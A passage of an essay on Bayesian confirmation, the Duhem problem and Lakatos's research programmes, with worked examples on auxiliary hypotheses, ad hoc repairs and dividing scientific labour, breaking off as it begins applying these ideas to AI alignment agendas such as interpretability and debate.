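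Mayo replies with the example of a student, Mary, who comes from a group in which only one person in 1,000 is ready for college. Mary passes an admissions test that every ready student passes, along with 5 per cent of the others. By Howson's reasoning she is almost certainly not ready, and he would have said the same if she had failed, so no result could have shown that she was ready. If she had come from a school where half the students were ready, the same result would have made it about 95 per cent probable that she was ready. Mayo wants to know what can be learned about Mary from her result, whatever the other students are like.

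In *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, Dethier (2025) finds that Mayo is right to reject the charge of fallacy. The statisticians who developed these tests did not intend them for cases in which a known frequency provides a prior, and Mayo allows Bayes's theorem in such cases. But Dethier doubts that her further arguments will persuade anyone not already sympathetic to her kind of statistics.

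If astronomers had known how often mirrors distort in the sun, both sides could have used that figure at Sobral. Nobody has a comparable figure for theories of gravitation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested estimating one from how often similar hypotheses succeed. Mayo asks which hypotheses count as similar. She also does not see how knowing that 60 per cent of them had succeeded would help her assess the particular hypothesis being tested.

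The lunar case shows a limitation of Mayo's own method. In the 1850s, astronomers could not measure tidal friction separately. By her method, they should have concluded that nothing had yet shown Newton's theory to be wrong and that they did not know what caused the discrepancy. This conclusion is reasonable, but it does not include how far the anomaly should have lowered their confidence in the theory, which the Bayesians wanted to calculate.

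Laudan (1997), in *How about bust?*, agrees with Mayo that the Bayesian treatment fails, but warns that she risks solving a different problem from Duhem's. Mayo replies that Laudan is the one who has changed the problem, from Duhem's question of which hypothesis was at fault when a prediction failed to the question of which large-scale theory scientists should prefer.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

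To estimate r, an astronomer needs an opinion about the whole catch-all, including theories nobody has invented. Mayo objects that a subjective Bayesian can justify a small value of r simply by saying she believes no plausible rival would lead her to expect E.

Abner Shimony, another philosopher of science, advised Bayesians to give fairly low priors to the hypotheses under consideration, so that some probability is left for those nobody has considered. Dorling left only 0.1 for all the rivals to Newton's theory. Lowering the prior of T to 0.5 would not change his result much, since the odds on T would still fall by only 3 per cent. But an astronomer who follows Shimony's advice must also ask what the unknown theories would predict. Suppose she divides her credence in the rivals equally between theories she can describe, for which r is 0.02, and theories she cannot, for which her best guess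 is 0.5. Her overall r is then 0.26, which is 13 times Dorling's figure. Dorling did allow for uninvented theories when he arrived at 1/50, but he had no way to check whether he had allowed enough.

Salmon thought that nobody could estimate the probability of evidence on the catch-all, because "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science". He proposed comparing only theories that someone has actually put forward. For two such theories, T₁ and T₂, Bayes's theorem gives:

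P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

The overall probability of E cancels, which removes the catch-all from the comparison. If a theory does not entail E by itself, Salmon adds the auxiliary it needs. Each combination then gives E a probability of 1, so the better combination is the one that was more probable beforehand. In the lunar case, an astronomer could compare Newton's theory plus the right amount of tidal friction with a theory in which gravity travels at the speed needed to produce the acceleration.

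From this she can tell which of the two is more probable, but both could still be very improbable. Earman asks how anyone could make decisions with such ratios, since the usual Bayesian decision theory needs the probabilities themselves. Mayo objects that the proposal relies entirely on the priors. If the astronomer tries to derive those priors from earlier evidence by Bayes's theorem, she will need the catch-all again.

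A list of known theories can omit the one that explains the evidence, as happened with Mercury's orbit. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's closest point to the sun was shifting faster than Newton's theory allowed. Astronomers blamed the assumption that there was no unseen matter near the sun, and some searched for a new planet there. Suppose one of them had Dorling's priors and used his r of 0.02 because she knew of no good rival that explained the shift. Her credence in Newton's theory would have stayed high, at 0.897, and her credence that there was no such matter would have fallen to 0.003. She would have been wrong about both. General relativity, which Einstein completed more than fifty years later, explained the shift. Dorling's small r worked better for the moon, because general relativity makes no noticeable difference to the moon's acceleration.

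Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this kind of oversight is common. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of and missed others that the same evidence supported about as well and that later scientists accepted. Much of his evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He infers that today's scientists are probably missing such alternatives too. His main target is the belief that our best theories are true, but his argument also casts doubt on low estimates of r. An astronomer who knows of no rival that predicts E has examined only the rivals she can think of, and those may be a poor sample. The argument doesn't provide a better estimate of r, though, because unknown rivals may exist without predicting this anomaly.

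Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argued in 2015 that a failure to find alternatives to a theory can still be evidence for it. They assume that scientists do not know how many satisfactory alternatives exist. If there are few, the theory is more likely to be right, and scientists are more likely to find no alternative. An unsuccessful search therefore raises the probability that there are few alternatives, and so the probability that the theory is right.

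For example, suppose a scientist thinks it equally likely that T has no alternatives or exactly four. If there are none, T must be right, and if there are four, it has a one-in-five chance. Her prior for T is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If a search would miss all four with probability 0.3, finding nothing raises her credence in T to 0.82. But if the problem is so difficult that a search would miss all four with probability 0.95, finding nothing raises it only to 0.61. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger include the difficulty of the problem in their model for this reason. Their argument also does not work for someone who is certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

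They were concerned with the probability of T, but similar reasoning applies to r. If many capable people have looked for a rival that explains E and found none, this is some evidence that few such rivals exist. The evidence is weak if few people have looked, but by 1853 astronomers and mathematicians had worked on gravitation for more than 150 years.

A further difficulty arises if scientists already know the evidence. For someone who is certain of E, the probability of E is 1 whether or not she supposes that T is true, so Bayes's theorem leaves her credence in T unchanged. Astronomers had known about the moon's acceleration for decades when Adams corrected the calculation, so taken literally the theorem implies that E could not have affected their opinion of Newton's theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Dorling avoids it by asking how someone would have bet on the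 observed value before anyone had discovered the effect. Mayo does not know how to work out such odds, and she asks why they should matter to a scientist who already knows about the effect.

### How much depends on r

The table applies Dorling's formulas to two scientists, with three values of r for each. The first has the same priors as Dorling's astronomer. The second gives her theory an even chance and is 90 per cent confident in her auxiliary hypothesis.

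| Prior of T | Prior of A | r | New credence in T | New credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.837 | 0.070 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.783 | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.459 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.692 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.818 |

The astronomer can be badly wrong about r and still reach much the same verdict. Even if r is 1, she should think Newton's theory probable and blame A. Only a rival theory could push r high enough to change that, and it would have to make E much more probable than a failure of A would, as Einstein's theory did in 1919. The second scientist's verdict depends entirely on r. If r is 0.02, she should blame A and keep most of her confidence in T, but if r is 0.5, she should keep A and give up T.

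Researchers in a young field are more likely to be in the second scientist's position. Their theory has had few successes, so they have little reason to start with a credence of 0.9. They may also trust their methods more than their theory. Mayo cites the philosopher Ronald Giere, who observed that scientists know far more about their experimental technology than about the subject they are investigating. It is also especially hard to estimate r in a young field, because few people have worked out what the rival theories would predict.

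The second scientist's verdict is so sensitive to r because she is so confident in A. Dorling's formula multiplies r by the odds on A, which are 9 for her but only 1.5 for the astronomer. If she gave A a prior of 0.6 instead, her final credence in T would be between 0.29 and 0.49 for any r between 0.02 and 1. A mistake about r would then matter less, but she would also learn less about her theory from the experiment.

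A separate test of A, of the kind Mayo demands, could free her from having to estimate r. On Dorling's assumptions, her credence in T would return to 0.5 if she became certain that A was false, and she would have to give up T if she became certain that A was true. The predictions of theories that nobody has thought of would not matter in either case.

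## Progress, degeneration and ad hoc repairs in Bayesian terms

Dorling set out to explain only one part of Lakatos's methodology, the protection of the hard core. According to the PhilArchive abstract of his 1979 paper, a refutation may have "astonishingly little effect" on a scientist's confidence in the core, as Lakatos held. Michael Redhead's 1980 paper had a more ambitious title, *A Bayesian Reconstruction of the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. A reconstruction of the whole methodology would also have to cover what scientists do after blaming an auxiliary hypothesis. Lakatos wanted the replacement to predict new facts, and he counted it against a programme if a long run of replacements predicted nothing new.

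### Repairs that rescue a theory and repairs that do not

Scientists who blame A usually replace it with a new auxiliary, A′, that makes T agree with E. Popper and Lakatos both distrusted ad hoc repairs, which scientists make only to remove an anomaly. Howson and Urbach think Bayesians need no separate rule against such repairs. T and A′ together can never be more probable than A′ alone, so an improbable A′ makes the repaired theory improbable too.

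One of their examples is Immanuel Velikovsky's book *Worlds in Collision*. Velikovsky, a psychiatrist, claimed that giant comets passing close to the Earth had caused biblical miracles such as the parting of the Red Sea. Such comets should have caused upheavals worldwide, but only isolated reports survive. Velikovsky answered that the events had been so terrible that humanity had repressed almost all memory of them.

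Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, compares this with the discovery of Neptune. Uranus deviated from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Le Verrier independently calculated that an unseen planet in a particular orbit would account for the deviations exactly. This repair was also made to save a theory, and it was also improbable beforehand because it specified the planet's orbit so precisely. Yet the astronomer John Herschel declared that the calculations had established the planet's existence "with a certainty hardly inferior to that of ocular demonstration".

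Strevens calls a rescue of a theory T glorious if T loses little or no probability and the new auxiliary hypothesis A′ becomes probable. He calls it desperate if T loses a lot and A′ stays improbable. He admits that these definitions only redescribe the difference. He explains it with his measure of the refutation's effect, on which the less probable of T and the original auxiliary hypothesis A takes more of the blame. Astronomers were almost certain of Newton's theory and thought another planet quite possible, so they rightly blamed the accepted list of planets. Most people found Velikovsky's comets far less credible than the assumption that humanity does not forget such catastrophes, so for them his theory took more of the blame.

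This shows why astronomers should have given up A, but not why they came to believe one particular A′. According to Strevens, A loses a lot of probability, and most of it goes to the few alternatives that predict E. Suppose an astronomer gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.95 and, independently, gives 0.8 to the accepted list of planets, 0.001 to a planet in Neptune's orbit and 0.199 to unspecified disturbances. Newton's theory plus the new planet makes the observed deviations certain, Newton's theory plus the accepted list rules them out, and every other combination gives them a probability of 0.0001. By Bayes's theorem, her credence in the new planet rises from 0.001 to 0.975, while her credence in an unspecified disturbance falls from 0.199 to 0.02.

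An unspecified disturbance would also have saved Newton's theory, but it could have produced almost any orbit. The calculation therefore supports Lakatos's preference for repairs that make definite predictions, but not his demand for new facts, because deviations the astronomer already knew about make her nearly certain of the planet before anyone has looked for it. Searching for a planet could also produce false sightings. As the psychologist Gershman recounts in *How to never be wrong*, many astronomers reported seeing the planet that Le Verrier inferred inside Mercury's orbit, although it did not exist.

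Gershman concludes that "ad hoc" is only a label for hypotheses with low priors and high likelihoods. The hypothesis that Neptune existed fits that description as well as Velikovsky's hypothesis of collective amnesia does, so the label does not separate good repairs from bad ones. The Bayesian verdict also depends on whose priors one uses. Strevens allows that Velikovsky may have been rational, if he was more confident in his theory about comets than in human memory. People with different priors can more easily agree on whether a repair predicts anything new, which is the question Lakatos asks.

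However, Lakatos's requirement is too strict for ordinary cases. Someone who already thought the bulb in her torch was probably dead can blame it for the darkness without predicting anything new. As Strevens points out, an auxiliary hypothesis that was probable before the anomaly needs no further defence.

### Facts that scientists already knew

Lakatos preferred predictions such as Halley's to explanations after the fact, but Bayes's theorem uses only priors and likelihoods, not the date of a discovery. A scientist who learns the results of two experiments, such as Holt's and Clauser's, ends with the same credence whichever result comes first.

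The problem of old evidence goes further than Lakatos's view, because it would leave known facts with no weight at all. Mercury's orbit then couldn't have supported general relativity, although physicists have always considered it some of the best evidence for the theory. Howson and Urbach advise scientists to conditionalise on a known fact as though they did not yet know it, which makes old facts count exactly as much as new ones. Strevens objects that this breaks the rule of conditionalisation, which uses a person's actual credences.

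Other Bayesians have suggested that the scientist instead learns that T entails E. She may discover this long after she learned E, and the discovery can raise her credence in T. But someone who designs a theory to entail E knows about the entailment from the start, so on this proposal E gives her theory no support. A follower of Lakatos might welcome that result, but Strevens considers it a defect. Special relativity deserved credit for treating moving magnets and moving coils alike, and Darwin's theory deserved credit for explaining how species arise, even though Einstein and Darwin designed their theories to do these things.

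Some of Lakatos's followers came to judge whether a fact supports a theory by how scientists had used the fact, rather than by when they learned it. Worrall contrasts a theory whose supporters adjusted its auxiliaries to produce a result with one that yields the result without such adjustments and also predicts something else that experiments confirm. By this standard, Mercury's orbit can support general relativity even though astronomers had known about it for decades, because Einstein did not adjust his theory to fit it.

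Strevens thinks that the suspicion of fitted results is justified in one case, in which a theory has an adjustable quantity and could have accommodated any likely result. The result then supports a particular value of the quantity but not the theory itself. He leaves the proof to his readers, but a simple example shows how it works. Suppose an experiment has ten possible results, all equally likely if neither of two theories is true. The first theory predicts result 7. The second has an adjustable quantity with ten equally likely values, each of which predicts a different result.

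Suppose result 7 occurs. Its probability was 0.1 if neither theory is true. The first theory gave it a probability of 1, so that theory's odds against "neither theory" rise tenfold. The second also gave it 0.1, so its odds do not change. Within the second theory, the probability of setting 7 rises from 0.1 to 1. Both theories now fit the result perfectly, but the second has gained no support because it could have fitted any other result equally well. This agrees with Worrall's judgement without referring to what anyone knew or intended.

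The date can still matter to an outsider who does not know how flexible a theory is. Suppose a true theory is certain to agree with the result and a false one has a 1 in 10 chance. If the theorists published before the experiment, agreement raises the odds on their theory tenfold. If they published afterwards, the outsider may think there was an even chance they would have adjusted the theory to fit whatever happened. A false theory would then have agreed with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so agreement raises the odds only by a factor of about 1.8. If she could check how they had derived the result, she would learn nothing more from the date.

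### The core as a higher-level hypothesis

The theory with the dial resembles a research programme because it combines one core with many possible versions of the belt. In *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (2010), Henderson, Goodman and colleagues propose a general model of this kind and apply it to Lakatos's programmes and to Thomas Kuhn's similar notion of a paradigm. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, a higher-level theory determines how specific theories can be constructed and makes some of them more probable than others, but only the specific theories predict data.

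If T is the core and A₁, A₂ and so on are complete alternative sets of auxiliaries, the likelihood of the core is an average over all its versions:

P(E | T) = P(E | T and A₁) × P(A₁ | T) + P(E | T and A₂) × P(A₂ | T) + …

Dorling's calculation is the simplest case, in which the core has only two versions, one with A and one with not-A. Each added version that fits the data badly takes some of the prior probability from the others and lowers the average probability that the core gives to the data. A core that could accommodate anything therefore gives a low probability to whatever happens, even if its best version fits perfectly.

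Henderson and colleagues demonstrate this by taking points from a cubic curve, adding random noise and comparing families of curves as explanations. With only a few points, the family of straight lines was the most probable. The more complex families contained curves that fitted better, but also many more that fitted badly. As the number of points grew, the more complex families became more probable than the straight lines.

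One level higher, they compared two ways of constructing curves, from powers of x or from sine waves. The points came from a cubic, but sine waves were better supported at first, and powers of x overtook them only after enough data had accumulated. Neither choice predicts any data point by itself, so the data support or undermine it only through the specific curves it generates. A core can gain or lose support in the same way, even though it entails no predictions without auxiliaries.

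Henderson and colleagues also use the model to answer an objection that goes back to Popper. Every straight line is also a quadratic curve whose squared term is zero, so "the curve is a line" can never be more probable than "the curve is a quadratic". They reply that scientists compare the recipes, which exclude each other even if some of the curves they produce coincide. Suppose the recipe for lines has a probability of 0.6 and the recipe for quadratics 0.4, and a tenth of the curves the second produces are straight. The probability that the curve is a line is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and the probability that it is a quadratic, in the sense that includes lines, is 1, even though the recipe for lines is more probable than the recipe for quadratics.

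Two programmes can therefore arrive at the same specific theory but receive different amounts of support from it. This is close to Lakatos's complaint about programmes that only accommodate known facts, and it explains why he appraised programmes instead of single theories.

Henderson and colleagues note that the penalty for flexibility works only if the versions that fit the data best do not have much higher prior probabilities than the others. Scientists who write their auxiliary hypotheses after seeing the data can easily persuade themselves that the version that fits was always the natural one. To apply the penalty to a real programme, a historian would have to find out which versions its members thought probable before they saw the data.

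A recipe for constructing theories also partly resembles Lakatos's positive heuristic. Newton's credence in his first model, a single point-like planet, was zero, but he began with it because it would lead him to better ones. The probabilities in the hierarchical model measure how likely each version is to be true, so they give no reason to work on a version that is certainly false.

### A series of anomalies

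Lakatos set no limit to the number of failures that a programme may survive. Dorling's formula covers one anomaly, and the following calculation is an extension of it, not his own. Suppose that each anomaly involves a fresh auxiliary, independent of T and of the other auxiliaries, with the same prior and the same r. Each one divides the odds on T by the same amount, so after n anomalies:

new odds(T) = odds(T) / (1 + r × odds(A))ⁿ

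The table starts from Dorling's priors of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for each auxiliary.

| Number of anomalies | Credence in T if r = 0.02 | Credence in T if r = 0.1 | Credence in T if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Successes have the opposite effect. Lakatos asked only that new predictions prove correct "every now and then", and we can use the same assumptions to calculate how often that has to be. With the lunar figures, one success multiplies the odds on T by 30 and each failure divides them by 1.03, so one success offsets about 115 failures. If r is 0.5, it offsets only about five. If the predictions are also vague, so that a failure of A would produce the observed result half the time instead of one time in 20, it offsets only one or two. A Bayesian could call a programme degenerating when its successes are too rare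 to offset its failures, a threshold that depends mainly on what the rivals predict.

The assumptions of independence are easy to violate. Suppose that r is 0.5 and all five anomalies involve the same auxiliary. The first lowers the credence in T from 0.9 to 0.84, as before, but the next four raise it to almost 0.90. After the first anomaly, T survives only in combination with not-A, so further anomalies of the same kind do not count against it, but they do count against the rivals combined with A. If each anomaly had involved a different auxiliary, the credence in T would have fallen to 0.35. A scientist assessing her programme therefore has to judge whether the five anomalies are separate problems or the same one.

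T and the auxiliaries may also depend on each other because scientists have tested them together. Each failure then lowers T's probability more than the formula indicates.

The assumption that r stays the same is the least realistic. Dorling's 0.02 was the share of the credence in the rivals that went to theories that could predict the anomaly without tidal friction. Suppose that these theories would also predict every later anomaly, whether or not the auxiliary involved is true, and that the other rivals would do so only if the auxiliary is false. Each anomaly then increases the successful theories' share of the credence in the rivals. After five anomalies the share is about two-thirds, and r has grown with it.

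With this change, ten anomalies lower the credence in T to 0.04 instead of 0.87. The credence falls below 0.5 at the seventh anomaly, whereas with a constant r it would do so only at the 75th. A programme can survive many anomalies if a different rival explains each one, but not if a single rival explains them all. Lakatos would have agreed, since he held that scientists do not refute a theory until they have a better one.

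Often nobody has thought of the better theory when the anomalies appear. Strevens describes two ways to give a new theory a prior. Scientists can use credence they had reserved for the catch-all, or they can take some from every existing theory. Once the new theory has a prior, they can work out what it would have predicted, and their credence in T may collapse without any new observation. The second method is awkward because, if the existing theories had a total probability of 1 beforehand, the scientists should have been willing to bet at terrible odds that no plausible new theory would ever appear.

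### Stable beliefs outside science

Gershman applies the same reasoning to people in general. He argues that even a rational person could resist contrary evidence if she holds her central beliefs strongly and has two expectations about the world. One is sparsity, the expectation that only a few of the possible auxiliary hypotheses have much probability. The other is determinism, the expectation that causes almost fully determine what happens. After an anomaly, most of the probability then goes to auxiliaries that make the anomaly nearly certain, so the central belief can explain it as well as any rival can.

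This argument needs a qualification, because someone who expects only a few auxiliaries to matter does not know beforehand which ones. Suppose A has a prior of 0.6 and 20 equally likely replacements, only one of which would predict the anomaly when combined with T. The probability of the anomaly if T is true and A false is then 1/20, however few auxiliaries she expects to matter. If her rivals to T also give it 1/20, her credence in T falls from 0.9 to 0.78. If they predict it with certainty, her credence falls to 0.15. As in Dorling's cases, her credence in T stays high only if its rivals also give the anomaly a low probability.

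There is good evidence that people expect hidden causes. In an experiment by Laura Schulz and Jessica Sommerville, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something unseen was preventing it from working. Studies of stereotypes show a pattern much like that of the repeated anomalies. Renée Weber and Jennifer Crocker found that people revised a stereotype more when contrary traits were spread over many members of a group than when a few members had them all. Explaining away traits spread over many people takes many excuses, rather than the one needed for a few exceptional people.

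The most direct test that Gershman reports is a 2018 experiment by his own group, in which people chose between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold. The experimenters said in one condition that a tycoon sometimes replaced a mine's contents with gold, and in the other that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. They didn't say when this happened. Rocks are better evidence about a mine in the tycoon condition, and people learned more from them in that condition. The experimenters controlled the auxiliary hypothesis, so the result is stronger evidence than an explanation devised afterwards.

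Even so, it shows only that people take auxiliaries into account, which they might do without following Bayes's theorem exactly. In earlier experiments, people typically used both priors and likelihoods but gave one or the other too much weight. Gershman says that to test his account properly, researchers would have to establish people's hypotheses, priors and likelihoods independently, and that nobody has yet done this systematically.

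## Believing a core theory and working on its programme

A scientist who keeps the core of her programme after an anomaly may go on believing the core theory T, or she may go on working on it, adding auxiliaries and testing predictions, whatever she believes. The calculations so far concern only belief. They give an astronomer a credence of 0.897 in Newton's theory but do not settle whether she should spend the next ten years on the motion of the moon.

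Larry Laudan drew this distinction in 1977, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on historicist theories. He advised scientists to accept the research tradition (his rough equivalent of a programme) that has solved the most problems, and to pursue the one that is solving them fastest. Scientists could then have good reason to work on a young programme long before they had good reason to believe its core theory. His rule is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to count problems, so the motions of the planets might count as one problem or eight.

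### What Lakatos permits

Lakatos does not convert a programme's record of predictions into a probability that its core is true. For him, whether a change is progressive does not depend on what any scientist believes.

A programme can even progress with a core that nobody could consistently believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lakatos gives the example of Niels Bohr's work on the atom, which rested on assumptions that contradicted each other. A contradiction has probability zero, so no evidence could have raised a Bayesian's credence in Bohr's core as a whole. Lakatos still thought it rational for Bohr to set the inconsistency aside for a while and carry on.

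Lakatos did not mean his appraisals as instructions, either. He says that people once hoped methodology would give scientists rules for solving problems, but that modern methodologies only appraise existing theories. He considers it rational to work on either of two competing programmes, or on both. Newton, for example, developed Descartes's theory that vortices carry the planets in order to show that it conflicted with Kepler's laws.

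A scientist may even stay with a degenerating programme after a rival has overtaken it. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game," Lakatos writes, but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk, so she must not deny the programme's poor record. He adds that she will mostly have to work in private, because editors should refuse papers that only restate her position or explain away contrary evidence, and research foundations should refuse to fund her.

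### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend objected that such a standard forbids nothing, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. The standard could guide scientists only if it came with a time limit. Lakatos set no limit, and Feyerabend dismissed his standards as verbal ornament.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection as a dilemma. If scientists must leave degenerating programmes and funders must stop paying for them, some programmes that would have recovered will be abandoned. If everyone may carry on regardless, the standard can be used to call a programme degenerating but not to stop anyone from working on it or funding it.

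Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with giving advice about what to do. Lakatos's standard forbids only hiding a programme's failures. But his remarks about editors and foundations are advice, and a scientist who cannot publish or pay for equipment gains little from being free to continue. The first half of the dilemma therefore still applies to him.

Urbach supplied an example of the danger in a 1974 paper on IQ research, written with Lakatos's active help. He argued that the environmental programme, which attributed differences between groups to their environment, was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. A foundation that had acted on Urbach's appraisal in 1974 would have stopped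 funding that programme 13 years before Flynn's report.

Lakatos saw successive drafts of Feyerabend's argument during the last six years of his life, but his surviving letters contain no developed answer to it. According to the encyclopedia, the problem is still open.

### The expected value of one more worker

A Bayesian can treat the choice of a programme like any other decision under uncertainty. For each option, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the option's expected utility. She chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Mayo observes that this approach suits Thomas Kuhn's account of theory choice, because for Kuhn choosing a theory meant deciding to work within it.

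Suppose a scientist has a credence of 0.2 in the core of programme X and 0.6 in the core of programme Y. Few people work on X, and if its core is true, one more worker would raise its chance of success by 2 percentage points. Y is crowded, so even if its core is true, one more worker would add only 0.5 points. Suppose also that success would be equally valuable in either programme, and that neither can succeed if its core is false. Then:

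gain from joining X = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points

gain from joining Y = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points

She should join X, even though she thinks its core is probably false and Y's core is three times as likely to be true. If success in Y were worth over a third more than success in X, she should join Y. The advantage of X also shrinks as other people join it. Once another worker would add only 1.5 points to X, the two programmes are equally good choices.

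Howson and Urbach's calculations did not determine how low a scientist's credence must fall before she drops a theory. In this example she should leave X when her credence in its core falls below 0.15, because the gain from working on it is then less than 0.3 points. If Y became more crowded, this threshold would be lower. Whether a single anomaly should make her leave depends on r. By Dorling's formula, if the auxiliary had a prior of 0.6, the anomaly would lower her credence to 0.195 with an r of 0.02, so she should stay, but to 0.125 with an r of 0.5, so she should leave.

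X is the better choice as long as its core is more than a quarter as probable as Y's, so the choice between them depends only on the ratio of the two credences. This partly answers Earman's question of how anyone could make decisions with Salmon's ratios. The ratios are enough to choose between two programmes, but not to decide whether either is worth pursuing.

Work on a programme can also provide evidence about whether its core is true. Suppose that one more worker would add only 1.2 points to X, so that a year there is worth 0.24 points, against 0.3 for Y. Suppose too that a year's work on X has a 0.8 probability of an encouraging result if the core is true and 0.1 if it is false, and that the result has no bearing on Y. The probability of an encouraging result is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. Such a result would raise the scientist's credence in X's core to 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67, which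 would make a second year on X worth 0.8 points. After any other result she would move to Y, for 0.3 points. Her second year is worth 0.24 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.3 = 0.42 points on average. Starting with X gives her 0.66 points over two years, against 0.6 for two years on Y, even though X is the worse choice for the first year alone.

The assumption that a programme with a false core achieves nothing is too strict. It would make Bohr's work worthless from the start, because his core had a probability of zero. Stas's analyses went against Prout's hypothesis but still improved the measurement of atomic weights. A scientist should therefore also count what her work might achieve if the core theory T is false, such as better methods or a successor to T. The more she expects to achieve in that case, the less her decision to work on the programme depends on her credence in T.

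Mayo doubts that philosophers who want evidence to decide between theories should welcome such calculations. She warns that a utility calculation "opens theory choice to all manner of interests and practical values". The value of success could include a prize, a company's profits or, for Sir Oliver Lodge, the hope of talking to his dead son. Her worry is most serious if choosing a theory means accepting it as true. Utilities do not appear in Bayes's theorem, so a company that would profit from X has a reason to pay for work on it but no extra reason to believe it. Interests can still affect belief indirectly, because they influence which experiments scientists carry out. Without funding for work on T's rivals, scientists do not find out what those rivals predict and can only guess r.

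### Dividing a community between programmes

The scientist choosing between X and Y took everyone else's choices as given, but Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a whole community should divide its efforts. He imagines that in 1787 the evidence gave a probability of 0.51 to the phlogiston theory, on which burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and 0.49 to Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. An experiment then reverses the two figures. If all chemists work on the more probable theory, they all switch to Lavoisier's as soon as they hear the result. Anyone directing the community would have wanted some chemists working on each theory.

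Kitcher does not think separating belief from pursuit solves the problem by itself. Someone who wants true beliefs should apparently also pursue the better-supported theory, because work on a theory that is probably false is likely to produce more falsehoods. He thinks working on the less probable theory starts to look rational only when we consider the scientist as a member of a community. Newton's work on vortices suggests an exception, since someone working alone can also develop a theory in order to refute it.

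Kitcher's simplest model concerns chemists who want to discover the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. In one version, a method's chance of success with n workers is:

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success the method would have with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly its chance approaches p as workers are added. In an illustrative case with 100 chemists, p is 0.6 for the first method and 0.3 for the second, and k is 0.05 for both. Each new worker then closes about 5 per cent of the remaining gap between the method's chance and p. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the chance that one of them succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

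| How the chemists choose | First method | Second method | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| They divide in the best way | 57 | 43 | 0.83 |
| Each tries to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 0.81 |

The last row illustrates Kitcher's claim that selfish chemists may do better than high-minded ones. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. A chemist on the crowded first method can therefore improve her chances by moving to the second, and chemists keep moving until nobody gains by it. This can fail when a method needs many workers before it makes any progress, because nobody gains by being the first to switch. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory could overcome this by taking a whole group along. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues more generally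 that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on such an invisible hand.

For rival theories, Kitcher supposes that one of the two is true, with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and that q₁ is slightly larger. If everyone works on the first theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, when the true theory overcomes its anomalies and its rival fails to do so. Let p now be the probability that a true theory overcomes its anomalies when enough people work on it. With enough workers for both theories, dividing is better if:

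p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is only 0.02 × u₁, so dividing is almost always better. If p is 0.7 and u₂ is 80 per cent of u₁, the left-hand side is 0.56 × u₁. For an astronomer who gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and a single rival 0.1, the right-hand side would be larger, at 0.8 × u₁, and by this calculation everyone should work on Newton's theory. The argument for dividing is therefore strongest when the theories' probabilities are close, as Kitcher assumes.

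Kitcher also values small minorities who defend unpopular theories. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than if they had all given up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a serious criticism of Kitcher's model, which assumes that scientists know how each method's chance of success depends on the number of people using it. Real scientists could not know this so precisely, and supporters of different methods would probably not even agree on which was more likely to succeed. According to the encyclopedia, it is also implausible that many scientists would knowingly choose the less promising option. But they may not need to. If scientists start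 with different priors, some will work on the less popular theory because they believe it.

Kitcher replies that exact probabilities of success are an idealization, like the exact credences that philosophers assign to theories. Scientists often have a rough sense that too many people are using one method, or that another needs more people to have a chance. This reply is a good defence of his claim that a community can make a mistake by having everyone work on the most probable theory, since that holds for a wide range of numbers. It does not help much with an individual's choice. If one more worker would add 1.4 points to programme X instead of 2, the gain from joining it would be 0.28 points and the scientist should join Y. She probably could not tell in advance whether the figure was 1.4 or 2.

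## Two disappointing results in AI alignment research

Researchers in AI alignment look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. They pursue different agendas, each of which develops one idea about how to do this. Supporters of two agendas have had to explain disappointing results. One agenda tries to split an AI system's internal activity into features that people can understand. The other has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a weaker judge find the right answer. In both cases, the fault could lie in the idea itself (T) or in the way researchers tested it (A).

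### From theories to agendas

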